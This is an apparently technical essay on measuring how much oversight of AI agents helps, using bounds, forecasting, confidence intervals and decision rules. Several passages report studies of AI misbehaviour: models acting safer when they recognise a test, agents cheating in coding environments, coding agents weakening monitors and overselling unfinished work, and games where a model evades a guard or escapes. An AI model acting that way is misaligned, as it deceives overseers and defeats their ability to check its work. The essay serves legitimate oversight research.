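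A company could test this step by planting whole series of related attempts and counting the series in which its staff recognise at least one attempt as serious. If they do so in 60 of 100 series, the estimate is 60%, and it requires no assumption about how the attempts within a series are related.

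## From the study to deployment and stronger models

Every estimate so far applies to the tasks, agents and reviewers in a particular study. A company also needs to know how much oversight will help on next month's tasks and with the stronger agents it will use next year. An estimate that is correct for the study may not hold for either.

The formula for a monitor's benefit in "Assumptions about direction" shows one reason. Suppose that in a trial, 10% of tasks fail without review, and reviewers rescue 78% of the failures and spoil 2% of the successes. The benefit is 7.8 − 1.8 = 6 percentage points. The company then switches to a better agent that fails on only 2% of tasks. With the same rescue and spoil rates, reviewers now rescue about 1.6% of all tasks and spoil about 2.0%, so review does slight harm. The better agent's remaining faults may also be harder to spot, which would make the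 result worse.

### Task types the study left out

Suppose the agent stays the same, and the task types in the trial make up 70% of its work in deployment. Nobody has tested review on the other 30%. The overall benefit is

(70% × 6) + (30% × the effect on the other types)

The first product is 4.2 points. The average effect on the other types could be anything from −100 to +100 points, so the second product is between −30 and +30. The overall benefit is therefore between −25.8 and +34.2 points.

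If the company assumes that the effect on the other types is at most 10 points either way, the second product is between −3 and +3, and the overall benefit is between 1.2 and 7.2 points. The breakdown value is 14 points, because review would have to lower the rate of good outcomes on the other types by 14 points to cancel the 4.2-point gain.

One measurement can partly replace an assumption. If the company finds that 90% of the untested types end well without review, review can raise that rate by at most 10 percentage points.

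| What the company knows or assumes about the other 30% (invented example) | Lowest benefit | Highest benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −25.8 | +34.2 |
| 90% end well without review | −22.8 | +7.2 |
| The effect is at most 10 points either way | +1.2 | +7.2 |
| 90% end well without review, and review does no harm on average | +4.2 | +7.2 |

The range also changes as people find new uses for the agents. With the 10-point limit, the company can no longer rule out overall harm once the tested types fall below 62.5% of the work.

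The 6-point benefit may not hold even for the tested types, because the mix of tasks can change. Suppose half the trial's tasks were payments, with a benefit of 10 points, and half were research, with a benefit of 2. If payments make up only a fifth of the tested types in deployment, the average benefit for those types is 3.6 points. The company can make this correction if the benefit for each type stays the same.

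### Bounded variation

Limits like the 10 points above are examples of what Manski and Pepper (2018), in *How Do Right-to-Carry Laws Affect Crime Rates?*, call bounded-variation assumptions. Dozens of studies had produced no consensus on whether laws that let people carry guns raise or lower crime. Manski and Pepper limit how much crime rates can vary across years and states, rather than assuming, as researchers often do, that without the law a state's rate would have equalled its own rate in another year or the rate in another state. They apply these limits to Virginia, Maryland and Illinois.

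The assumption is that two settings would have rates y₁ and y₂ that differ by at most δ under the same treatment. The limit δ works like d in "How far an assumption can fail", but it limits the difference between settings instead of between reviewed and unreviewed tasks.

Suppose the company ran its trial in April, when 90% of tasks ended well without review. It now reviews everything, and in July 94% of tasks end well. The missing figure is July's rate without review. The company could limit it in two ways:

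- If the rate without review has moved by at most 3 points since April, it is between 87% and 93%, and the benefit in July is 1 to 7 points.
- Another team, which has no review, has a rate of 88% in July. If the two teams would differ by at most 4 points without review, the missing rate is between 84% and 92%, and the benefit is 2 to 10 points.

If both limits hold, the missing rate is between 87% and 92%, and the benefit is 2 to 7 points. But if the other team's rate were 80%, the second limit would give 76% to 84%, which doesn't overlap with the first limit's range, so at least one limit would have to be wrong.

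The company still has to choose δ. It can reasonably start from past changes in its own fault rates, but they are weak evidence about a kind of change it hasn't seen before.

### Forecasting fault rates before release

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI, gives some evidence on how much rates of misbehaviour change between a test and real use. The researchers took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An AI grader counted several kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the new model's release, they ran the same grader on its real conversations.

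Across 60 comparisons, forecast and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. Differences between the simulated and real environments caused most of the largest errors. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about a factor of 2.5.

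Forecasts can have a high correlation and still be no better than a simple guess. For GPT-5.4 overall, assuming no change from the previous model did about as well as the simulation. The simulation was more useful for misbehaviour whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, where it came closer than that assumption in 8 of 11 categories.

Forecasting a benefit is harder than forecasting a fault rate, because a benefit is the difference between two rates. Suppose the company forecasts a fault rate of 10% without oversight and 5% with it, and each forecast could be wrong by a factor of two. The true rates are then 5% to 20% and 2.5% to 10%, so the benefit is between −5 and +17.5 points. If both forecasts are wrong by the same factor, the benefit is between 2.5 and 10 points. As with a fallible judge, the company needs to know whether the errors are the same in both arms.

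### Whether gains on a test predict gains in use

Companies often improve an oversight method by trying many changes and keeping those that score better on a test. This works only if gains on the test predict gains in use. Schultzberg calls this condition trial-level surrogacy, a term from medicine, where a surrogate is a quick measurement used in place of the outcome that matters. Biomarkers that correlate with survival across patients don't necessarily predict which treatments will lengthen lives.

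An accurate test can show an improvement that has no benefit in deployment. Suppose a new version of a monitor catches 5 more planted faults in every 100, and experts agree with every verdict. If human reviewers already catch faults like those 5, the number of faults reaching customers won't change.

Schultzberg contrasts trial-level surrogacy with unit-level surrogacy, in which the treatment affects the outcomes of individual cases within one trial only through the surrogate. He proves that either kind can hold without the other. A company therefore has to study trial-level surrogacy directly, by measuring the effects of many past changes both on the test and in randomised experiments in deployment. Each change counts as one observation, however many tasks it involved.

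The usual summary of the relationship is R², the share of the variation in real effects that a straight line based on the test effects would predict. Sampling error in both measurements makes R² look too small. In one of Schultzberg's invented examples, the true R² is 0.6 but the uncorrected estimate is 0.24. Subtracting the known sampling error from the variation in each measurement removes most of this distortion.

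Schultzberg then derives a rule for handling each new change. If the estimated probability that the change does no good in use is below some limit, such as 10%, the company adopts it on the test result alone. If the estimated probability that the change helps is below the same limit, the company drops it. Otherwise, the company runs an experiment.

He tried the rule on 183 headline changes from experiments by the news site Upworthy. GPT-4o-mini rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected R² was only 0.023. A headline would have needed a rating gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale to be adopted without an experiment, so the rule required experiments for all 183.

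This is a weak result for a test that measured clarity when the outcome was clicks, and another rating might have done better.

The rule assumes that the next change comes from the same population as the past ones, which Schultzberg identifies as his strongest assumption. Mixing different kinds of change can also create a false relationship. He constructs two groups in which the test predicts nothing, but combining them gives an R² of 0.81. The same could happen if a company combined small edits to a monitor's instructions with replacements of its underlying model. Replacements might have larger average effects both on the test and in use, even if the test results didn't distinguish good replacements from bad ones.

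Once a company starts adopting changes based on test results alone, it stops collecting the data that would show whether the test still works. Schultzberg recommends still running experiments on a random share of the changes the company would otherwise have adopted directly.

### Models that behave differently when tested

Test results may also mislead because the model recognises the test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own behaviour came from evaluations or from real use. It labelled 98.9% to 100% of records from traditional evaluations as evaluations, compared with 5.38% of real conversations and 5.12% of simulated ones. This shows that the model can tell traditional evaluations from real use when asked, but not that it behaves differently as a result.

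Other work has found differences in behaviour, in both directions. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research describes experiments in which removing a model's awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour, while adding awareness reduced it, so tests would make such a model look safer than it is.

peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a similar effect with a programming environment designed to tempt models into cheating. Adding a line that called the environment a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. The author calls this quick experiment tentative, but it suggests that a check on one version of a model may not hold for the next.

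Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, found the opposite gap when they studied how OpenAI's agents responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in safety evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for shifted its success rate, in opposite directions for correct and incorrect descriptions. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong guess about the purpose.

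A company therefore can't apply one standard correction to test results. Even knowing the direction of the gap wouldn't be enough to determine whether a test overstates the benefit of oversight. Suppose a monitor cuts the fault rate in a test from 4% to 1%, a benefit of 3 points. In real use, the agent is less careful, and 10% of tasks would have a fault without the monitor. The benefit is 7.5 points if the monitor still prevents three quarters of the faults, but 2 points if the agent also hides its faults better and the monitor prevents only a fifth of them.

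Randomly assigning oversight to real tasks avoids most of this problem, because neither arm is an artificial test. The company still has to decide whether agents should know about the monitoring. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on research by the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that models sometimes perform differently when they are monitored. If the monitor also deters bad behaviour, a trial that hides it from the agents will not measure that part of its benefit.

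### Debate with five pairs of models

The same oversight method can work for some models and fail for others, even within one experiment. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* compared debate with consultancy for five pairs of models. In each pair, the stronger model answered a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and argued for its answer. The weaker model then judged whether the answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model acted as a critic and could agree or disagree with the answer.

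The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers. For each kind of answer, let h be the number that the judge labels rightly and m the total number of mistakes the judge makes on both kinds. Then

F1 = 2h / (2h + m)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two F1 scores. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are correct and a lazy judge approves all of them. The judge is right 70% of the time, but the F1 scores are 82% for correct answers and 0% for incorrect ones, so macro-F1 is only 41%.

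| Task | Stronger model | Judge | Gain in macro-F1 from debate, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 (+7.3 with simpler instructions) |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 (could be chance) |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 (could be chance) |

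In the three pairs where debate helped, judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected correct ones about as often as before.

The researchers propose that debate helps under two conditions. The critic must be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must check the critic's claims instead of summarising them. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was about as accurate as the judge, and judges checked answers much less often once a critic had spoken.

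This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same five pairs it explains. Both conditions held in three pairs and both failed in two, so the experiment can't show whether either is enough alone. The three successful pairs were also the most capable, which could have contributed to their success in other ways. The researchers treat the explanation as a hypothesis and tested it only on tasks where a program could check the answer.

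The range of −0.2 to +15.7 doesn't bound the gain for a company with a sixth pair. Even if all six pairs were random draws from one population, the sixth would be equally likely to have any rank from lowest to highest, so it would fall outside the range of the other five a third of the time. With n earlier pairs the chance is 2 / (n + 1), so it would take 39 earlier pairs to bring it down to 5%. The researchers also didn't draw their pairs at random, and a model released next year can't have been in the population they chose from. With no assumptions, a company whose judge scores 70% with consultancy knows only that debate will change the score by between −70 and +30 points.

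A better use of the study is for the company to test the two conditions on its own models, with tasks whose answers it knows. Any resulting gain in macro-F1 would still not measure a reduction in faults, because the score also depends on the share of answers that are wrong. A judge that approves 90% of correct answers and rejects 60% of wrong ones has a macro-F1 of 76% if 30% of answers are wrong, but 64% if only 5% are.

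### Oversight as the gap in ability grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to predict what happens when the overseer is much weaker than the system it oversees. They had models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from evading oversight. The games were Mafia (finding a hidden culprit among the players), Debate (judging which side is right), Backdoor Code (finding a flaw hidden in a program) and Wargames (stopping a simulated AI from escaping).

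Each model received a separate Elo score, a rating system from chess, for each role in each game. If Houdini's score is g points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(g/400))

A Guard that is 400 points behind wins about 9% of the time. Engels and colleagues fitted lines relating these scores to general ability, measured by ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbots' answers. They then extended the lines to larger gaps in ability.

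"Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" also considers nested oversight, in which a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Every step has to succeed, so the overall chance of success was calculated by multiplying the chances for each step. With the best number of steps and a gap of 400 points in general ability between the first model and the last, the estimated chance of success was 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. The chances generally fell as the gap grew.

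These figures are success rates, so measuring benefit requires comparing them with a baseline. A judge who picks a side at random is right in half of all debates, while random players almost never win the other games. Debate has by far the highest success rate of the four games but the smallest gain over random play, about 1.7 points.

The extrapolation assumes that the fitted lines continue beyond the models in the experiment and that neither side reaches a level where more ability stops helping. The second assumption can fail even in a simple setting. When Engels and colleagues had models write programs for a counting game, performance levelled off once the models found the best strategy.

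Backdoor Code shows how a linear trend might not stay linear. Stronger Houdinis won more often because they more often wrote a hidden flaw that worked, not because they hid it better. Once a model nearly always writes a working flaw, it has little room left to improve that way. If it then learns to hide flaws better, the Guard's chances could fall again.

An invented example shows how much the slope matters. Suppose the Guard and Houdini are evenly matched when their general ability is equal, and each extra point of general ability gives Houdini one extra point in the game, a slope of 1. If Houdini is 400 points more capable, the Guard has a 9% chance of winning. If the slope could be anywhere from 0.5 to 1.5 beyond the tested range, the Guard's chance is between 3% and 24%.

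Multiplying the results for single steps also assumes that those results still hold when the steps form a chain. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and acknowledge that errors could compound or partly cancel across the chain. They also instructed models to act deceptively, and models that deceive for other reasons may behave differently.

### When the next model is harder to monitor

A company could also assume bounded variation across generations of models. Suppose a monitor's benefit was 6 points with one agent, 5 with its successor and 3 with the next. The largest change so far is 2 points. If each of the next two changes is no larger, the benefit will be between 1 and 5 points for the next agent, and between −1 and 7 for the one after that.

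Recent evidence gives a reason to doubt such a limit. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks monitorability, which its *Technical primer* (2026) defines as how well people can tell from an AI system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) reports that many properties that make monitoring possible are weakening in AISI's tests of new models, some faster than the researchers expected.

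These findings suggest that the largest past change is not a reliable upper limit on the next one, though they don't show how much any particular monitor's benefit will fall. If the company allows a change of 4 points instead of 2, the range for the next agent widens to −1 to +7, which includes zero. A new randomised trial with that agent would replace the assumption with a measurement.

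## Sampling error and rare harms

The ends of a range are estimates too, so they have sampling error. Suppose the company in the running example had only 1,000 tasks, with the same percentages. If the hidden difference between the groups is at most 2 points, the estimated range is still 3 to 7 percentage points, but each end now has a standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) of about 1.6 points. More data would reduce that error, but the range would still be 4 points wide.

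### Covering the range or covering the true value

A 95% confidence interval comes from a procedure that contains its target in 95% of repeated samples. For a single number, the usual interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, which leaves a 2.5% chance of missing on each side. When the estimate is a range, the company has to decide whether the target is the whole range or the true benefit within it. Imbens and Manski (2004), in *Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, prove that an interval covers the true value at least as often as it covers the whole range, because any interval that contains the whole range also contains the true value.

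To cover the whole range, the company extends both ends by 1.96 standard errors and gets −0.2 to 10.2 points. It can use a smaller margin if it only wants to cover the true benefit. Suppose the true benefit is 3 points, at the bottom of the range. The interval misses it if the interval's lower end falls above 3. The interval's upper end would almost never fall below 3, because the estimated upper end would have to be about four standard errors too low. The company can therefore put the entire 5% risk on one side and use a multiplier of 1.645, which gives an interval of 0.3 to 9.7 points that excludes zero.

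The smaller multiplier isn't safe when the range is narrow, because the true value is then close to both ends and the interval could miss it on either side. Imbens and Manski choose the multiplier C that solves

Φ(C + width / standard error) − Φ(−C) = 0.95

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z.

| Width of the range, in standard errors | Multiplier for 95% coverage of the true value |
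|---|---|
| 0 | 1.96 |
| 0.5 | 1.77 |
| 1 | 1.68 |
| 2 | 1.65 |

Using 1.645 everywhere would also have the absurd result that a weaker assumption could give a narrower interval. If the company assumed no hidden difference, its interval would be 6.4 points wide. If it then allowed a difference of 0.05 points and switched to 1.645, the interval would shrink to 5.5 points.

The formula requires the width of the range, which the company here knows because it chose the 2-point limit. In other cases it must estimate the width. Stoye (2009), in *More on Confidence Intervals for Partially Identified Parameters*, found that Imbens and Manski's final result relied on a hidden assumption that, in effect, this estimate is almost exact when the true width is close to zero. Stoye explains in a 2007 draft that the assumption holds when the range comes from missing outcomes, because a company with no missing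 outcomes can see that the width is zero. The assumption can fail when separate data determine the two ends, for example when last April's records give one limit and another team's records give the other. Stoye offers a different interval for such cases. It is empty if the estimated lower end is far enough above the estimated upper end, which is a sign that the assumptions conflict.

A company that always reports the tightest of several estimated bounds will also tend to report a range that is too narrow. Suppose two methods both give a true lower bound of 3 points, and each estimate has an independent standard error of 1 point. The higher of the two estimates will average about 3.6 points.

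### Checking the results repeatedly

A 95% interval is valid for one look at the data. A company that checks its results every day and stops when the interval excludes zero has many chances to mistake random variation for a real effect.

Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 streams of agent runs with random human audits, recomputing the confidence interval after every run up to 3,000. The ordinary 95% intervals contained the true success rate after every run in only 53.5% of the streams. In the other streams, someone who stopped at the wrong time would have reported an interval that excluded the true rate. The alternative they tested, a confidence sequence, contained the true rate after every run in 99.5% of the streams.

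A confidence sequence is a series of intervals with at least a 95% chance that every one of them contains the true value. The method resembles betting against each possible value. Take a fault rate of 10%. A gambler starts with $1 and bets that faults are more common than that: each fault multiplies the money by 1.9, and each sound task multiplies it by 0.9. If the rate really is 10%, the bet is fair, because

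(10% × 1.9) + (90% × 0.9) = 1

By Ville's inequality, a gambler who starts a fair game with $1 has at most a 1-in-20 chance of reaching $20, however long the game lasts. If the money reaches $20, the company can discard 10% as a plausible rate. This takes about 25 tasks when the true rate is 30%. Ameur and colleagues bet in both directions with stakes of several sizes, and their interval contains every value they have not yet discarded.

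The confidence sequence is less precise, since on average it was wider than the ordinary interval at the last look. The guarantee also requires the true rate to stay the same, so it doesn't apply if the company updates the agent partway through. If the company can wait, it can instead fix the number of tasks in advance and calculate one ordinary interval at the end.

### No harm in 3,000 tasks

The usual standard error formula fails when a harm never occurs in the data, because it gives a margin of zero, as if the harm were impossible.

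If each task independently has a probability r of causing the harm, the chance of seeing none in n tasks is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%. For 3,000 tasks,

(1 − r)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so r = 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.0998%

or about one task in 1,000. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, and for small r the logarithm of 1 − r is close to −r, so the limit is approximately 3/n. This is the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disastrous complication, for samples of more than 30 patients. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

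Comparing two arms is harder. Suppose a trial finds 2 serious harms in 3,000 tasks without an oversight method and none in 3,000 tasks with it. To be 95% confident about both rates together, the company can calculate an exact 97.5% interval for each.

| Arm (invented trial) | Harms in 3,000 tasks | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the method | 2 | 0.006% | 0.270% |
| With the method | 0 | 0% | 0.146% |

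The benefit ranges from −0.14 (0.006 − 0.146) to 0.27 percentage points, so the trial is consistent with no benefit or even some harm.

This interval is somewhat wider than necessary because it combines the extreme rates from both arms, but a direct test leads to the same conclusion. If the method made no difference, each of the two harms would be equally likely to occur in either arm, so both would occur in the arm without the method a quarter of the time. If no harms occurred with the method, there would have to be at least six without it for a two-sided test to be significant at the 5% level. At a rate of 2 in 3,000, the company would need about 9,000 tasks in each arm to expect six harms without the method, and it would still need to see none with it.

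*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining limits from the rule of three makes the estimate increasingly pessimistic. Suppose the company checks the same 3,000 tasks for ten kinds of harm and finds none. The limit on the share of harmful tasks is still 0.1% for all ten kinds together, because none of the 3,000 tasks had any of these harms. Adding the ten separate limits of 0.1% would raise it to 1%.

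### The base-rate ceiling

If r₀ is the harm rate without the method and r₁ the rate with it, then

benefit = r₀ − r₁, which is at most r₀

because r₁ can't be negative. In the invented trial, the company can be 95% confident that r₀ is at most 0.21%. No oversight method could therefore lower the harm rate on those tasks by more than 0.21 points. A vendor who promises to prevent 90% of serious harms is promising at most 0.19 points.

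The ceiling depends only on r₀, so the company can estimate it before building any oversight method. If 3,000 tasks without oversight produce no harm, the ceiling is 0.1 percentage points for every method. A reduction that small could still be valuable if a single harm would be disastrous.

### A measured base rate

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), published in August by the AI research organisation Transluce, estimates such rates for coding agents from 8,600 real sessions. Some sessions came from SWE-chat, a public collection, and the rest from Transluce's own work. The study measured monitor evasion, in which an agent weakens monitoring or review without the user's permission, and overselling, in which it makes its work sound more complete or better tested than it was. A case was severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed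 code into production.

| Behaviour | Sessions | Any severity | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor evasion, SWE-chat | 4,990 | 14.7% | 1.9% |
| Overselling, SWE-chat | 4,788 | 34.7% | 1.8% |
| Monitor evasion, Transluce's own sessions | 3,671 | 0.7% | 0.0% |
| Overselling, Transluce's own sessions | 3,627 | 5.7% | 0.1% |

For sessions like those in SWE-chat, a new method could reduce severe monitor evasion by about 1.9 percentage points at most. The maximum is far lower for sessions like Transluce's own. The 0.0% rate there could mean no cases or one, because one case in 3,671 also rounds to 0.0%. The 95% upper limit on the rate is 0.08% with no cases and 0.13% with one.

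A trial must be much larger under the lower of these ceilings. To have an 80% chance of detecting that a method halved the rate, a trial would need about 2,400 sessions in each arm if the original rate were 1.9%, and about 47,000 if it were 0.1%.

An AI judge, Claude Opus 5, scored each session using a detailed written rubric. The researchers refined the rubrics by checking results from 100 random sessions and comparing them with a small set labelled by hand. As Transluce's longer account describes, they also had GPT-5.6 Sol argue against each severe verdict and then decide whether to overturn it. This step removes false alarms, which matter a great deal when harms are rare (see "Outcomes scored by fallible judges"), but it doesn't recover cases that the first judge missed. Transluce found that omissions, such as an agent declaring work ready without having started the required reviews, were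 especially hard to detect because the judge has to search the entire transcript for something that isn't there. The researchers also counted a case as severe only if the transcript alone could prove it. The true rates may therefore be higher.

The sessions were not independent either. One user accounted for 41 of the severe evasion cases in SWE-chat, almost half, possibly because that user's projects had explicit review rules for agents to break. Without those cases, the rate would be roughly 1%. An interval that treats all 4,990 sessions as independent is therefore too narrow. Ameur and colleagues simulated eight equally good systems tested on 40 code repositories with ten tasks each. Treating the tasks as independent led to at least one false claim of a difference 18.8% of the time, compared with 3.5% for a method that accounted for the grouping by repository.

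These rates were measured under existing oversight, since users were already watching many of the agents and some had automatic checks. The ceiling therefore applies only to what a new method would add. The SWE-chat rates also come mostly from sessions that used Claude Opus 4.6, which is no longer a current model.

### The chance of failure on the next task

A company may want a single figure for the chance that the next task will fail. Suppose its engineers are 95% confident, from testing and other evidence, that the agent's failure rate is below 0.1%. The chance that the next task fails could still be well above 0.1%, because the remaining 5% probability covers higher failure rates and could contribute most of the total.

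Something similar happened in the early 1990s, when British regulators assessed the software that would shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor. Experts couldn't agree that it would fail at most once in 10,000 demands, so after a wider review of the plant the regulators accepted a figure of one in 1,000. *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) explains that people were apparently fairly confident in the stronger claim, so the weaker one seemed safe enough to treat as true. The paper then works out when this reasoning is justified.

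Bayesian methods describe uncertainty about a failure rate as a probability distribution, and the chance of failure on the next task is the average rate under that distribution. Experts can rarely specify the whole distribution. Conservative Bayesian inference uses only what they are willing to state and finds the worst distribution consistent with it.

Let y be the claimed limit on the failure rate and x the doubt about it. In the worst distribution:

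- with probability 1 − x, the claim is true, but the rate is as high as the claim allows, which is y;
- with probability x, the claim is false, and the agent fails every time, a rate of 1.

The average is

y(1 − x) + x = x + y − xy

With x = 5% and y = 0.1%, this is about 5.1%. Nearly all of it comes from the 5% doubt. To get the average down to 0.1%, the engineers would need to be 99.91% confident that the failure rate is below 0.01%.

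The formula bounds a failure rate, not the benefit of oversight. If the engineers were 95% confident that the failure rate was below 0.1% both with and without oversight, and assumed nothing else, the benefit on the next task could be anywhere from −5.1 to +5.1 percentage points.

### Is the worst case too pessimistic?

The obvious objection to the formula is that nobody believes there is a 5% chance that the agent fails at everything. Bishop and colleagues agree that the formula is too conservative to be useful when it rests on prior beliefs alone, but their main reply is that a few successful tasks improve it greatly. A single success shows that the agent doesn't always fail, which rules out the worst distribution above. The new worst case is an agent that is bad enough to raise the average but could still have passed the test. The table applies their formula to the invented example.

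| Tasks completed with no failures (invented example) | Highest possible chance of failure on the next task |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5.1% |
| 10 | 0.28% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 1,000 | 0.10% |

No matter how many successes follow, the figure never falls below 0.1%, because the engineers didn't say how far below 0.1% the rate might be. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding a belief that the system might have no faults at all. In one of their examples, an expert is 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.05%. After 1,000 successes, the highest possible chance of failure is 0.052%. If the expert also gives a 50% chance to the system being faultless, the highest possible chance falls to 0.019%. Believing that a system might be faultless may be reasonable for a small, carefully checked program, but it would be hard to defend for an AI agent that handles open-ended requests.

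Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, defend an even more extreme result. Suppose the agent fails once in a million tasks, and the engineers have still stated only that they are 95% confident the failure rate is below 0.1%. The worst-case chance of failure on the next task is then 100%. The engineers' statement allows the whole 95% to be assigned to a rate of exactly zero, which the one failure disproves. Only the other 5% remains, and it can be assigned to a rate arbitrarily close to 100%.

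Salako and Muhammad call it "misguided" to dismiss such a result as too conservative, because it shows what the stated beliefs don't rule out. The engineers can avoid this result by also stating how likely the agent is to be very reliable but not perfect. Salako and Muhammad's point is a good defence of the method as a test of whether an argument is complete, but it gives little reason to treat 100% as a forecast.

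Conservatism can also require much more testing. Salako and Muhammad compare how many demands a system must handle without failure before there is a 99% chance that it will handle the next 46. An assessor who initially treats every failure rate as equally likely needs 4,602. A conservative assessor who states only parts of that belief needs 46,861, about ten times as many.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* objects instead that cautious figures may backfire when people use them in later decisions. It argues that "it is better to be candid than conservative", which means using all the available information and reporting the full distribution. Suppose one monitor has run for 3,000 tasks without a harm and another for 300. The rule of three gives upper limits of 0.1% and 1%, so a company that compared only the limits would choose the first, even if everything else it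 knew suggested the second was safer.

A candid estimate requires someone to supply the full distribution, but Bishop and colleagues note that experts struggle to state even one or two points on it. The company could report both figures, labelled as its best estimate and the worst case its stated beliefs allow. Neither figure is reliable if failures come in clusters. Salako and Muhammad report earlier work showing that even small departures from independence can change the conservative results significantly.

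## Deciding when the range includes zero

In "Assumptions about direction", trimming gave a range of −5 to +10 percentage points for the benefit. Suppose that range applies to the benefit over all tasks. The company should use the method on every task if the whole range is above zero, and on none if it is all below zero. Because this range includes zero, neither choice is better in every possible case. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that no way of choosing is then uniquely optimal, and that people can at most look for reasonable ones.

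### Three rules

In this invented example, 90% of tasks end well without the method, and between 85% and 100% would end well with it. We assume for now that using the method requires no resources.

*Maximin* means choosing the option with the best worst case. The worst case is 85% with the method and 90% without it, so the company rejects the method. It would also reject the method if the range were −0.1 to +10.

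*Expected value* requires a prior, which is a probability distribution over the possible benefits. Under a uniform prior, every value from −5 to +10 is equally likely. The average benefit is +2.5 points, so the company adopts the method for all tasks.

*Minimax regret* compares each choice with the best choice the company could have made if it had known the true benefit. The shortfall is the regret, and the company picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Let U be the largest gain (10), L the largest loss (5), and δ the share of tasks that get the method. Then

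regret if the method gains U = (1 − δ) × U

regret if the method loses L = δ × L

As δ rises, the first regret falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal:

δ = U / (U + L) = 10 / 15, or two thirds

| Share of tasks with the method (invented example) | Regret if the benefit is −5 | Regret if the benefit is +10 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10 | 10 |
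| One third | 1.7 | 6.7 | 6.7 |
| Two thirds | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| All | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Manski derives the same fraction for any choice between two treatments when nobody knows which is better.

The fraction depends on more than the midpoint of the range. The ranges −50 to +55 and +1 to +4 also have a midpoint of 2.5, but the company would use the method on 52% of tasks with the first range and on all tasks with the second. In the running example, the data alone gave a range of −56 to +44, so the fraction is 44% and the largest regret is 24.6 points. Stronger assumptions shrink that regret, but only if they are true, so the law of decreasing credibility applies to decisions too.

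Under maximin, the choice can also depend on whether the company already uses the method, even when the range for the benefit is the same. Suppose the company uses it on every task, 95% end well, and between 85% and 100% would end well without it. The benefit is still between −5 and +10 points, but the worst case is now better with the method, so the company keeps it. Minimax regret gives two thirds either way, because regret depends only on the difference between the options. Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026), in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*, make a related point about central banks: a worst case measured by total loss tends to be a state of distress in which every policy does badly, whereas regret leaves out the part of the loss that no policy could change.

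### Adding a cost

Suppose applying the method to a task costs $2, and the company would pay $100 to avoid one serious fault. The method must prevent a serious fault on 2% of tasks to break even, so its cost equals 2 percentage points. A cost of c points lowers both ends of the range by c, and the minimax-regret share becomes (U − c) / (U + L).

| Cost, in points (invented example) | Net benefit | Maximin | Uniform prior | Minimax regret |
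|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 to +10 | None | All | 67% |
| 2 | −7 to +8 | None | All | 53% |
| 3 | −8 to +7 | None | None | 47% |
| 8 | −13 to +2 | None | None | 13% |
| 10 | −15 to 0 | None | None | None |

Under the uniform prior, the company uses the method on all tasks until the cost passes 2.5 points, and then on none. Under minimax regret, the company stops using the method on an additional 7% or so of tasks for each extra point of cost.

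### The case for partial adoption

Manski compares partial adoption to an investor's diversified portfolio. A company that uses the method on every task risks a large loss if the method does harm, and a company that rejects it risks missing a large gain. Using the method on only some tasks guarantees some error but rules out the worst errors.

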